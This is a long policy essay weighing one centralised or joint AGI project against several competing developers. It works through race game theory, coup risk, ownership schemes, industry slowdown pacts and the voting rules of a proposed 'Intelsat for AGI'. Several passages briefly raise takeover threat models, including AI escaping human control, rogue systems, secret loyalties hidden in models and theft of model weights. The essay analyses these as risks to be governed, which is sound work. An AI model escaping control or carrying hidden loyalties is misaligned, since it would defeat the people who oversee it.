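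A country can gain power abroad without its leader gaining power at home. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but this gave President Truman little extra power over Congress, because a bomb can't run a ministry or arrest an opponent. Advanced AI might do both. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore much more convincing when combined with Forethought's work on coups, which explains how leaders could use AI against their own institutions.

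Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal commands. Designing such a system takes time and public debate, and a race allows little of either. They also suspect that no design could effectively limit so much power, in which case the best we could hope for is an enlightened despot.

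They give an example of how racing could still seem rational. The US government believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad, so it decides to build. The example leaves out the danger to democracy. If there is also a 15 per cent chance that a superintelligence under human control would end American democracy, the total risk of building rises to 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent risk of holding back.

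Katzke and Futerman's main model has two states that each choose whether to race or hold back. A state gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. (The paper's table fits its text only if the column player's number comes first.) A state should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 points rather than 2) and race if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

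Holding back is the better choice for a state if the probability *p* that its rival holds back is above one-ninth, about 11 per cent. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspections could make cooperation possible even if they were far from perfect.

This result depends on giving only 2 points to a state that races alone. The number is low because that state risks war with its rivals, loss of control over the AI and the end of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, restraint would be worthwhile only if *p* were above one-half. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would make restraint worthwhile.

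People within a state may also disagree about this number. Most citizens would see the end of democracy as a terrible loss, but a president who would stay in power as a result might see it as a gain. The model can't represent this conflict because it treats each state as a single actor that wants to survive. Katzke and Futerman's argument gives voters and legislators a strong reason to oppose a race, but it may not persuade the person who would command the winning AI.

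### How likely is a decisive lead?

The world-government argument and the Manhattan Trap both depend on the winner being far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question this assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that it may be so gradual that no single step is decisive. A developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing, by contrast, seem to think that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone at lower levels.

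Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a large lead may be hard to get. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs (distillation). And military strength depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country can produce, which better software alone may not quickly increase.

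Rivals can also act against the leader. A state could steal the leader's model weights. When the paper appeared, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means protection against the best-resourced state attackers. If theft failed, a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

Neither theft nor bombing is a very reassuring check on the winner's power. Theft mainly helps states with skilled spies and enough chips to run what they steal, so it might produce two dominant powers instead of one. Bombing a data centre could start a war between nuclear states.

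An intelligence explosion might create a large lead before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make it harder to keep control of the AI, and that a state that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage. This is a good reason not to race, but it is a weaker reply to fears about concentrated power, because it only applies if the state loses control of its AI, which would be worse. They accept that none of their arguments is conclusive, since more efficient algorithms could help produce still more efficient ones, for example, and AI might help developers protect their weights.

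So far leads have been short. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises Schneier and Sanders's argument that Chinese open-weight models are close enough to the American leaders to put pressure on their prices. OpenAI also seems to have been close behind Anthropic, since the US government asked it to restrict one of its models less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

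But short leads today don't rule out a decisive one later. In the made-up example above, the leader starts only six months ahead and ends up ahead by five years' worth of progress. Current gaps are good evidence against a runaway winner if research stays at roughly its present pace or if several developers speed up together, but much weaker evidence if one developer speeds up first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also show how doubts about the lead change the incentive to race. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, then revise them. Only the order of these payoffs matters, so one can't compare their size with Katzke and Futerman's.

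| What happens | Katzke and Futerman | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advocates' numbers form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. With the revised numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

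Their case therefore depends on their further claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They could also have increased the last number in the column, since coming second is less of a disaster if the winner can't dominate the loser. If coming second were better than a mutual race, holding back would be at least as good as racing in every case.

### If nobody gets far enough ahead

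If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a race will probably leave several strong developers, and a joint project becomes harder to justify as protection against a single ruler. Suppose, using invented ratings, that the danger of concentrated power is 10 with continued competition, 40 with a joint project and 100 with a runaway winner. If *q* is the probability that a race produces a runaway winner, the expected danger of racing is 10 + 90*q*, so the joint project is safer if *q* is above one-third.

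The joint project's rating might also fall, because it would have trouble dominating countries that stayed outside if large leads are hard to get. It would still be a monopoly within its member states, since the ban on development outside the project would apply whether or not the project was ahead.

A takeover of one country remains possible even if no developer ever gets far ahead. A president with an army of loyal robots would only need to control more force than any opponent at home, not have better AI than China. Forethought thinks the risk of an AI-enabled coup is significantly higher with a single project but still serious with several equally capable companies.

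A winning company loses much of its power when rivals are close behind, because its government can buy AI elsewhere, as the Pentagon did in February, and can use a competitor's models to look for secret loyalties in the company's. But a president who controls a national project may be just as dangerous to the country's own citizens when a foreign rival is only a month behind as when the rival is far behind.

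## Would several competing projects keep power dispersed?

A developer's rivals limit its power only while they stay in business and act independently. A government might merge them, or they might agree among themselves on what to build. Defenders of competition also have to show that it doesn't cause worse harm in the meantime.

### What a merger would remove

According to Forethought's 2024 paper on merging the Western AGI projects, rival developers help outsiders by exposing each other's misconduct and by competing for trust. Customers who suspect that a model's advice quietly favours the company that built it can switch to another, so each developer has a reason to show that its model is impartial.

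Rivals also want to sell good models before anyone else does. According to the paper, this matters because future AI will likely let people shape their lives in ways they never could before. If one project kept such AI to itself, everyone outside would have less power relative to it, even if it never harmed them. A merger would also probably bring the project closer to the US government, according to the paper, which would make it harder for the two to check each other.

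Competition does not guarantee broad access to the best models or the exposure of misconduct. Anthropic had close rivals in April and still offered its best model to only about 50 organisations. Competitors can look for misconduct by testing a model that is on sale, but they cannot test one that its developer uses only internally, where a secret loyalty could do a lot of damage.

Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident about whether to merge AGI projects. It leans against a merger, partly because the benefits look smaller when examined closely. A merger would stop Western companies from cutting corners on safety to beat each other, but regulation might do much of that too. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead over China, but China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal model weights. A single project would have fewer systems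 to guard, but the government could help several companies guard theirs.

The paper also lists ways this could be wrong. Regulation might fail, China might lack the chips to speed up, or several companies might be impossible to secure. Somebody might design a single project with robust checks, though Forethought had seen no convincing design. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

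Two people who agree about the dangers of concentrated power could still disagree about a merger if they differ on how dangerous AI itself is. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10 per cent, the merger lowers it by only two points and does more harm than good, but if it starts at 50 per cent, the merger lowers it by ten points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship.

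### More projects, more chances of disaster

Supporters of centralisation reply that every extra project adds to the risk of losing control of AI, even if the projects do not race. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of building AI that escapes human control, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

However, the projects' failures are probably not independent. They use similar methods, so a flaw that one misses may be present in all of them. If their failures were perfectly correlated, the risk would be 5 per cent for any number of projects.

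The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough for disaster. If one success is enough to prevent it, the same arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion. If each project has a 40 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to align AI, five independent projects have a 92 per cent chance that at least one finds it. That project could use its own AI to examine its competitors' systems, or share its method with them, although that would mean giving away a valuable secret.

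The disagreement is largely about whether attack or defence is easier. If a single rogue system could release a pandemic that well-behaved AI couldn't stop, having fewer projects would be safer. If several well-behaved systems could contain a rogue one, a monopoly would be more dangerous, because there would be no comparable system to contain its AI if it went rogue.

More projects also give thieves more places to steal from. Suppose they have a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a well-guarded single project. If they instead have a 20 per cent chance against each of four companies, they have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one. Each company would have to reduce its risk to about 12 per cent to match the single project. Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier.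 A very large project would also have many staff and buildings to protect.

### One training project, many sellers

Forethought suggests a design that might combine the advantages of one project and several. A single project would do only the safety testing and the pre-training, an expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. The project would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best. The companies would fine-tune these models, adapting their behaviour to particular uses, and compete to sell them.

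The arrangement resembles a railway whose track owner may not run trains. The training project would have no products of its own to favour, and it couldn't use its AI for lobbying or propaganda without breaking the rules. Western companies would have no reason to race towards bigger pre-training runs, since only the project could do them. Customers could still choose between sellers.

Customers would have limited choice because every seller would build on the same underlying model. A secret loyalty that survived fine-tuning would reach all of them. A company that lost its licence would have no other model to build on. Whoever granted the licences would therefore have much of the power that the design is meant to remove.

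The project would also have exclusive access to its newest models while it did the necessary testing and perhaps used them for its own research. Suppose it released each model to the companies after three months. At the ordinary pace of progress, its internal models would be only slightly better than those on sale. If AI made research ten times as fast, they would be 30 months of ordinary progress ahead, and the staff's exclusive access to them would make a coup easier.

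A better rule would limit the gap in capability rather than the delay. Forethought suggests requiring a leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. Rivals could buy the equivalent of the leader's year-old model if effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, or of its five-week-old model if that growth took five weeks. However, every sale would create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

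### Power that nobody abuses

The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. The same objection applies to a project that held all the strongest AI, since everyone outside it would similarly depend on its goodwill, even if it were perfectly run.

This goodwill might not last either. People behave decently partly because they need one another's cooperation. If a project's leaders no longer needed anyone else's cooperation, they would lose this reason to behave well, and their jobs would attract people who want power for its own sake. A coalition of many governments would be better than one company, since its members would have to persuade each other. But the member countries' citizens would also need to accept and oversee the arrangement, and a rapid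 intelligence explosion would leave little time to ask them.

With several independent projects, people would depend less on any single one, because if one refused them, they could turn to another. This protection would largely disappear if the projects colluded.

### Spreading ownership instead

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership of AGI companies, whether there are several or only one. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

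Bostrom argues that property law may be more reliable than a new institution built for AGI, and that powerful shareholders would defend it. Rival states might also feel less need to race if they could profit from the winner. The industry already resembles this model, and moved a little closer to it when Anthropic went public in November.

However, investors can share in the profits without having control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares that all receive profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The table adds invented numbers of shares to this example.

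| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Part of profits (%) | Part of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 90 | 7.6 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 9 | 7.6 |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 84.7 |

In this example, the class C shareholders could outvote everyone else while receiving 1 per cent of the profits. Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely too, but suggests class C shares could go to founders and other key parties. A few founders could then decide what AGI does, even if people all over the world grow rich from it.

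Bostrom also compares the model with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. The national project scores about 0.96 even if every American has equal influence over it, because the other 95.8 per cent of humanity has none. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is slightly less concentrated by this measure, but the difference is weak evidence about control if votes don't follow shares. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the S&P 500 companies. If they held similar stakes in every AGI company, those companies would be less independent of each other than they appeared.

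Another of Bostrom's ideas would give foreign governments more direct control. Data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, the AI would stop only if at least six countries stayed silent. Countries could use this system to stop the AI but not to decide what it does. The host government would also physically possess the machines and might find a way around the lock.

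Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. With one, the government might waive competition law and restrict rivals' access to chips, deliberately creating a winner, though one with many owners. With several, a company that refused to build a harmful product might leave the market to a competitor. Wide ownership seems more useful as an addition to competition than as a replacement for it.

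### How long would several projects last?

The three leading American companies are also fairly evenly matched in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 39 per cent of the three companies' combined total, Google DeepMind 35 per cent and Anthropic 26 per cent. The sum of the squared shares, a common measure of concentration, is 0.34, close to the 0.33 that three equal shares would give.

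Of the three leading developers, Anthropic used the fewest chips, yet by September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the race. Its share may have grown since then, but the example suggests that a developer doesn't need the most chips to take the lead. That is encouraging for competition, although a merger between any two of the three would leave only two leaders.

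Rising costs could force developers to merge or drive one out of the market. If total revenue is *R*, and keeping up with the frontier costs each developer *C*, the market can support at most *R*/*C* equal developers. With revenue of $600 billion and costs of $150 billion per developer, four can survive. If costs double while revenue stays the same, only two can, but if both double, four still can. Forethought uses the same reasoning to argue that higher costs will not necessarily lead to a monopoly. The formula slightly overstates how many developers can survive, because competition lowers prices and so reduces *R*.

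AI that speeds up AI research is a more serious threat, because it could put one developer far ahead while the others were still profitable. Forethought thinks that outside oversight, cheap access to the leader's models and compulsory sales of older model weights could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely. A government would have to impose these rules before the leader became powerful enough to resist them.

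A government that wants AI for its army doesn't have to merge the companies developing it. Bostrom points out that the United States buys most of its advanced weapons from private firms such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, and closely controls these firms without owning them. It is their main customer, decides which staff can see classified information, and places its own inspectors in their factories. AI companies have many other customers, which gives them more independence. But if they came to depend on military contracts, AI capability would still be spread across several companies, while the authority to make decisions would move to the government.

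Newcomers help to keep the field competitive if they can catch up with the leader. Besides distilling the leader's outputs, they can start from an open-weight model that they don't have to pay to train. Open models do more to keep access wide than to keep capability equal. The best are only months behind the leaders, but in an intelligence explosion the same delay could leave them several generations behind. A newcomer with an open model would also have fewer chips than the leader, so it couldn't run nearly as many copies.

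### Common limits for rival companies

In 2026 the heads of the three leading companies proposed limits that would apply to all three while keeping them separate. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the companies would pay for. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), it would check models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. It would be led by the United States and modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers under government oversight.

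In June Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already asked for a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could block unsafe models. The only grounds for blocking a model would be the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made these dangers worse. Either a public agency or several licensed private bodies would test the models. The narrow grounds and the choice of testers would help disperse power by making it harder for a president to punish a company for its politics.

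By the autumn Amodei wanted to slow development as well, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would place evaluators inside the companies and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Developers would have to wait at least 60 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei still opposes stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

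A required wait after each new model slows an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI could build its own successor in 30 days. With a 14-day wait after each model, a developer could produce about eight generations a year. With a 75-day wait, it could produce three or four. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, followers could keep working while the leader waited, and the gap between them would shrink.

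OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, says that competition helps prevent concentration of power, but also calls for limits on superintelligence. OpenAI would limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it improves. Developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

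OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* words (or parts of words) that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). If it gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A legal limit based on perplexity would miss some gains in capability, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text and count words in the same way.

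A ceiling on capability would do more than a uniform speed limit to keep rivals equal. If everyone had to stop at the same level for a year, a developer six months behind could catch up, whereas slowing everyone down by half would leave the leader ahead. As algorithms improved, reaching the ceiling would also become cheaper, so new developers could join. Some of them might be careless or malicious, so dispersing capability would also carry risks.

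Checks before release could concentrate access to a model. The public would have to wait while inspectors examined it, but its developer could keep using it internally unless the rules prevented this. Amodei's speed limit would be better here because it would restrict the developer's own most valuable use of the model. A standards body that wanted to keep power dispersed would have to regulate internal use as well as sales.

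### A safety agreement or a cartel?

Rivals who agree to hold back can face legal challenges under American competition law. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the suit alleges that the companies agreed to slow AI development and relies on their public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers.

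The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and the exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

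It may also be unnecessary. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

Outsiders can't easily judge the companies' motives because greed and caution could lead to the same agreement. OpenAI said that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If all its rivals had paused too, that disadvantage would have been much smaller, and none of the companies would have had to spend as much on the next model to keep its customers. Cartels make money by limiting competition in this way, and safety agreements use the same limits to protect careful companies from reckless ones.

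Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. The same suspicion could apply to OpenAI, since a ceiling would help a company that is behind. Neither case proves bad faith. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which gave its rivals time to catch up.

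An agreement's terms are more informative than the motives behind it. A rule against training models above a certain capability leaves companies free to compete on price and quality below it. An agreement on prices or customers would have no safety purpose, and neither would a rule that let existing companies decide which newcomers get a licence. Expensive tests are a less obvious problem, because a company worth a trillion dollars can easily pay for them while a small one might have to sell itself to a larger rival. A fair system would therefore exempt weaker models or subsidise the tests.

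It also matters who sets the limits. If the three leading companies ran the standards body with one vote each, any two could impose a limit on the third. If the US government had the final word, it would have authority over all three. Either arrangement concentrates decision authority, but the companies would keep their own weights, chips and engineers, so a captured regulator would still face several organisations capable of building frontier AI. A merger would eliminate those separate organisations, and recreating them would be difficult. Regulated competition therefore seems a better protection against concentrated power than a merged project with the same rules, provided that the limits prevent a runaway lead.

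The main difficulty is that American limits don't bind China. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) thinks that making AI very safe will require slowing down for many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants an early pause in AI research and an international deal. Without a deal, a long American slowdown would let Chinese developers catch up with American ones and then overtake them. That would disperse capability at first, but it would also give the US government a reason to abandon the limits or merge American companies into a national project.

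## Does a joint project spread control or remove rivals?

A US government project that merged American AI companies would depend on chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, but neither country would have a say in what the AI did. A joint project would give such allies votes. In return, they would stop their own frontier training and put their money, chips and researchers into the common effort, which would leave fewer organisations able to resist it. Whether the votes made up for the loss of rivals would depend largely on the founding treaty.

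### Why several governments might be safer than one

Supporters of a joint project hope to make use of governments' distrust of each other. Forethought expects members to demand checks and balances because each will fear that another could use the project against it. Even a leader who wants unchecked power at home has a strong reason to deny it to a foreign leader.

Forethought also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one picked at random. Suppose each of nine leaders has a one in ten chance of being willing to seize power with AI, independently of the others. If one leader controls the project, the chance that this leader is willing is one in ten. If all nine have one vote each, the chance that a majority is willing is about one in 1,100.

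The second figure is far too optimistic, because a war or an economic crash could make many leaders more authoritarian at once. If we add a one-in-twenty chance of a crisis in which each leader has an even chance of going along with a seizure of power, the risk that a majority would be willing rises to about one in 40. The risk for a single leader is about one in eight, so the board still reduces the risk, but by a factor of about five instead of more than a hundred.

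Mutual suspicion among members also does not protect against an abuse they all favor. Nine governments would resist a plan to put one of them above the rest, but they might all welcome AI that monitors their own citizens. Forethought's draft treaty includes a promise to non-members not to use AI to persecute people at home, but the governments that made this promise would also decide whether to enforce it.

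Partners in a joint project would find it harder to keep secrets from each other. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that they would have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. A national project could hide all of this. The US government kept much of the Manhattan Project's funding secret from Congress, the cabinet and even the vice-president. This advantage of a joint project doesn't depend on voting rules, since a partner with no vote can still raise the alarm.

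### The Intelsat for AGI plan

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan is detailed enough to show who would control what. It is named after Intelsat, which several countries founded to own a global satellite network (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The plan has nine founding members. Five already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes": the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the production of advanced chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, in the hope that China will be more willing to join later.

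Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Companies, individuals and other countries could buy shares later.

| Who gets the shares | Share of equity (%) | Do they vote? |
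|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 | Only countries |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked a member. Half of the 10 per cent would go to these countries in equal shares and the other half in proportion to population.

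Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would accept less than a majority of the votes. It also rejects giving every country one vote, since about 100 smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. If votes were allocated by population, a country might be able to take control after AGI by multiplying its population very quickly, for instance with digital citizens. Fixed voting shares prevent this, but they could become badly out of date.

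In Forethought's main proposal, most decisions need a simple majority of votes, while major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

### Who could decide what

Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so it can pass any ordinary decision alone. By the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote is decisive, it has all the power over these decisions and the other members have none. Other countries hold shares, but the United States controls ordinary decisions as fully as it would in a national project.

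The United States can veto major decisions, since everyone else together has at most 48 per cent of the vote. Any four founders can also block one, because the remaining five are too few to pass it. The four chip-producing founders could do this together, so the Five Eyes countries need at least one of them to pass a major decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could also block a decision together.

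The nine founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, just above the 66.7 per cent that the two-thirds rule requires. If they all agree, the remaining countries could not block them, even with as much as 33 per cent of the project. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the United States and five of them would have 61.4 per cent, so they would need another 5.3 points from other countries.

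This arithmetic assumes that every share carries a vote. But if companies buy the 23 per cent on offer, or nobody does, only the other 77 per cent carries votes. If the project counts only those votes, the United States has 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and passes the two-thirds test by itself, which leaves only the count of founders to restrain it.

| Shares that carry votes | Total used for the two-thirds test | US share (%) | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
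|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52 | 14.7 points |
| All except the later buyers' | 77 | 67.5 | Nothing |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6 | Nothing |
| Only the founders' | 100 | 52 | Every founder with more than a third of a point |

The last two rows describe the same shareholders. If the project excluded non-voting shares when calculating percentages, the United States could reach two-thirds alone. If it included them, almost any founder could block a major decision. Forethought doesn't specify which method applies.

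When the United States has two-thirds of the votes, requiring a minimum number of founders to agree greatly reduces its power. A major decision then needs the United States and any five of the other eight founders, which gives the United States 25 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index and each of the others 9.4 per cent. Without that requirement, the United States has 100 per cent.

Forethought's draft treaty leaves out this count. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, so the United States could rewrite the treaty alone under the second or third row of the table. This looks like an oversight, because Forethought says it wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. It would be easy to fix, but a smaller founder that signed the draft unchanged could lose its protection in a single vote.

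The outcome could also depend on a tiny sale of shares. If the countries in good standing have votes, other countries need to buy only slightly more than 1 of the 23 points to bring the United States below two-thirds, compared with more than 11 if those countries have no votes.

It isn't clear whether countries in good standing have votes. Forethought distributes votes by equity, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. A board seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, and these countries would receive their equity without investing. Even if free shares counted, India would get only about 1 per cent, despite having more than a sixth of the world's people.

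Forethought also doesn't divide the 15 per cent among the eight smaller founders. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2 per cent, too little for a board seat. But its agreement would count as much as America's when the number of founders in favour is tallied, so it would presumably need some other way to state its views.

### Which decisions are major?

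The list of major decisions may matter more than the voting shares. In the main proposal, the list covers the basic rules the AGI must follow, the release of model weights and deployment. The draft treaty adds several others, including the choice of company, the exclusion of would-be members and the enforcement of the project's agreements. All other decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States decides them.

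Neither list mentions hiring or dismissing the project's director, dividing up its computing power, or deciding how staff may use a model before deployment. The last omission is especially serious, because an American president planning a coup could use the best models inside the project without deploying them.

Approving training runs outside the project isn't on the lists either, so the United States could let its own companies continue theirs and refuse permission to others. Inspectors would still have to check that the American companies' models could not automate much AI research.

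Making enforcement a major decision has the opposite problem. If the United States broke the treaty, the other members would need two-thirds of the votes to punish it, and the United States could veto the punishment.

In the earlier example with made-up leaders, the chance of support for a seizure of power depends heavily on which decisions are on this list. A major decision needs the American president and at least five of the eight other leaders, and with the same risk of a crisis, the chance that they would all support a seizure is about one in 110. An ordinary decision needs only the president, and the chance is one in eight. Smaller founders would therefore do better to demand that the internal use of models count as a major decision than to bargain over a few points of equity.

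### What members would give up

Before they join, the smaller founders have considerable power over the United States. Forethought says they could threaten, for example, to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, bar their citizens from working on American AI, or close their markets to it. They could also start a rival project, as France, Germany, Spain and the UK did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought suggests that they form a coalition before negotiating, to get better terms.

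Other countries would give up much of their bargaining power by joining. Members would agree to stop their own frontier training, and might promise to sell the most advanced chips only to the project. The United States would gain foreign money, first claim on scarce chips, and researchers who might refuse to work on a purely American project. Forethought describes this as a way for the United States to "entrench its dominance in AI by creating a monopoly".

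Germany and the Netherlands, two of the nine founding members in Forethought's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", are also backing the new European laboratory, which is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese providers. If they joined the project, they could not let the laboratory train frontier models without the project's approval, which the United States could refuse on its own. In exchange, each would get perhaps 2 per cent of the votes and could join three other members to block a major decision.

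Forethought accepts in its note on world government that outsiders would find a joint project harder to restrain than a national one. It still prefers a joint project, because the other members can oppose a government that becomes more authoritarian. But these members would have less leverage than they had before. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, for example, the project could keep using the chips it already owned. Threatening to stop exports would work best in the early years, when the project needed many more chips, and worst after it had built AGI and had the most power to abuse.

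The plan gives the smaller founders some physical protection. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and founders would hold emergency switches and parts of the encrypted weights. If these protections worked, they would matter more than the votes in a crisis.

A member might also want to leave, but the draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which countries may not withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A country that left anyway and resumed frontier training would lose its good standing, and the remaining members would cut it off from all AI-related trade.

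### Would states want to create it?

Finke raises the same worry about power from the point of view of governments that would have to sign an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI. One possible condition for relaxing the limit is the creation of a global AI project. Finke doubts countries would meet this condition, because a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of them, and governments rarely set out to create such a body.

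This objection is stronger for some countries than for others. New Zealand would be just as weak next to an American project as next to a joint one, and it would have no vote in the American one. The United States also has less to fear, because it could use its majority to dominate Intelsat for AGI. The most reluctant governments would probably be those that hope to build frontier AI themselves but would get few votes. France is an obvious example, since it is helping to found the European laboratory and isn't among the joint project's nine founders.

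Finke also points out that if countries can't lift the limits until a particular state has joined the global project, that state can keep the limits in force by staying out. A country the others need has similar power over the founding of any joint project, which is largely why Forethought offers the United States 52 per cent.

### An alliance that America leads

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The closest model is the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, in which allies helped pay for an American-led project and received different levels of access in return. Belfield expects the partners to have no formal share in decisions, because voting might cause deadlock or let them outvote the US government. The US government would notify or consult them and then decide.

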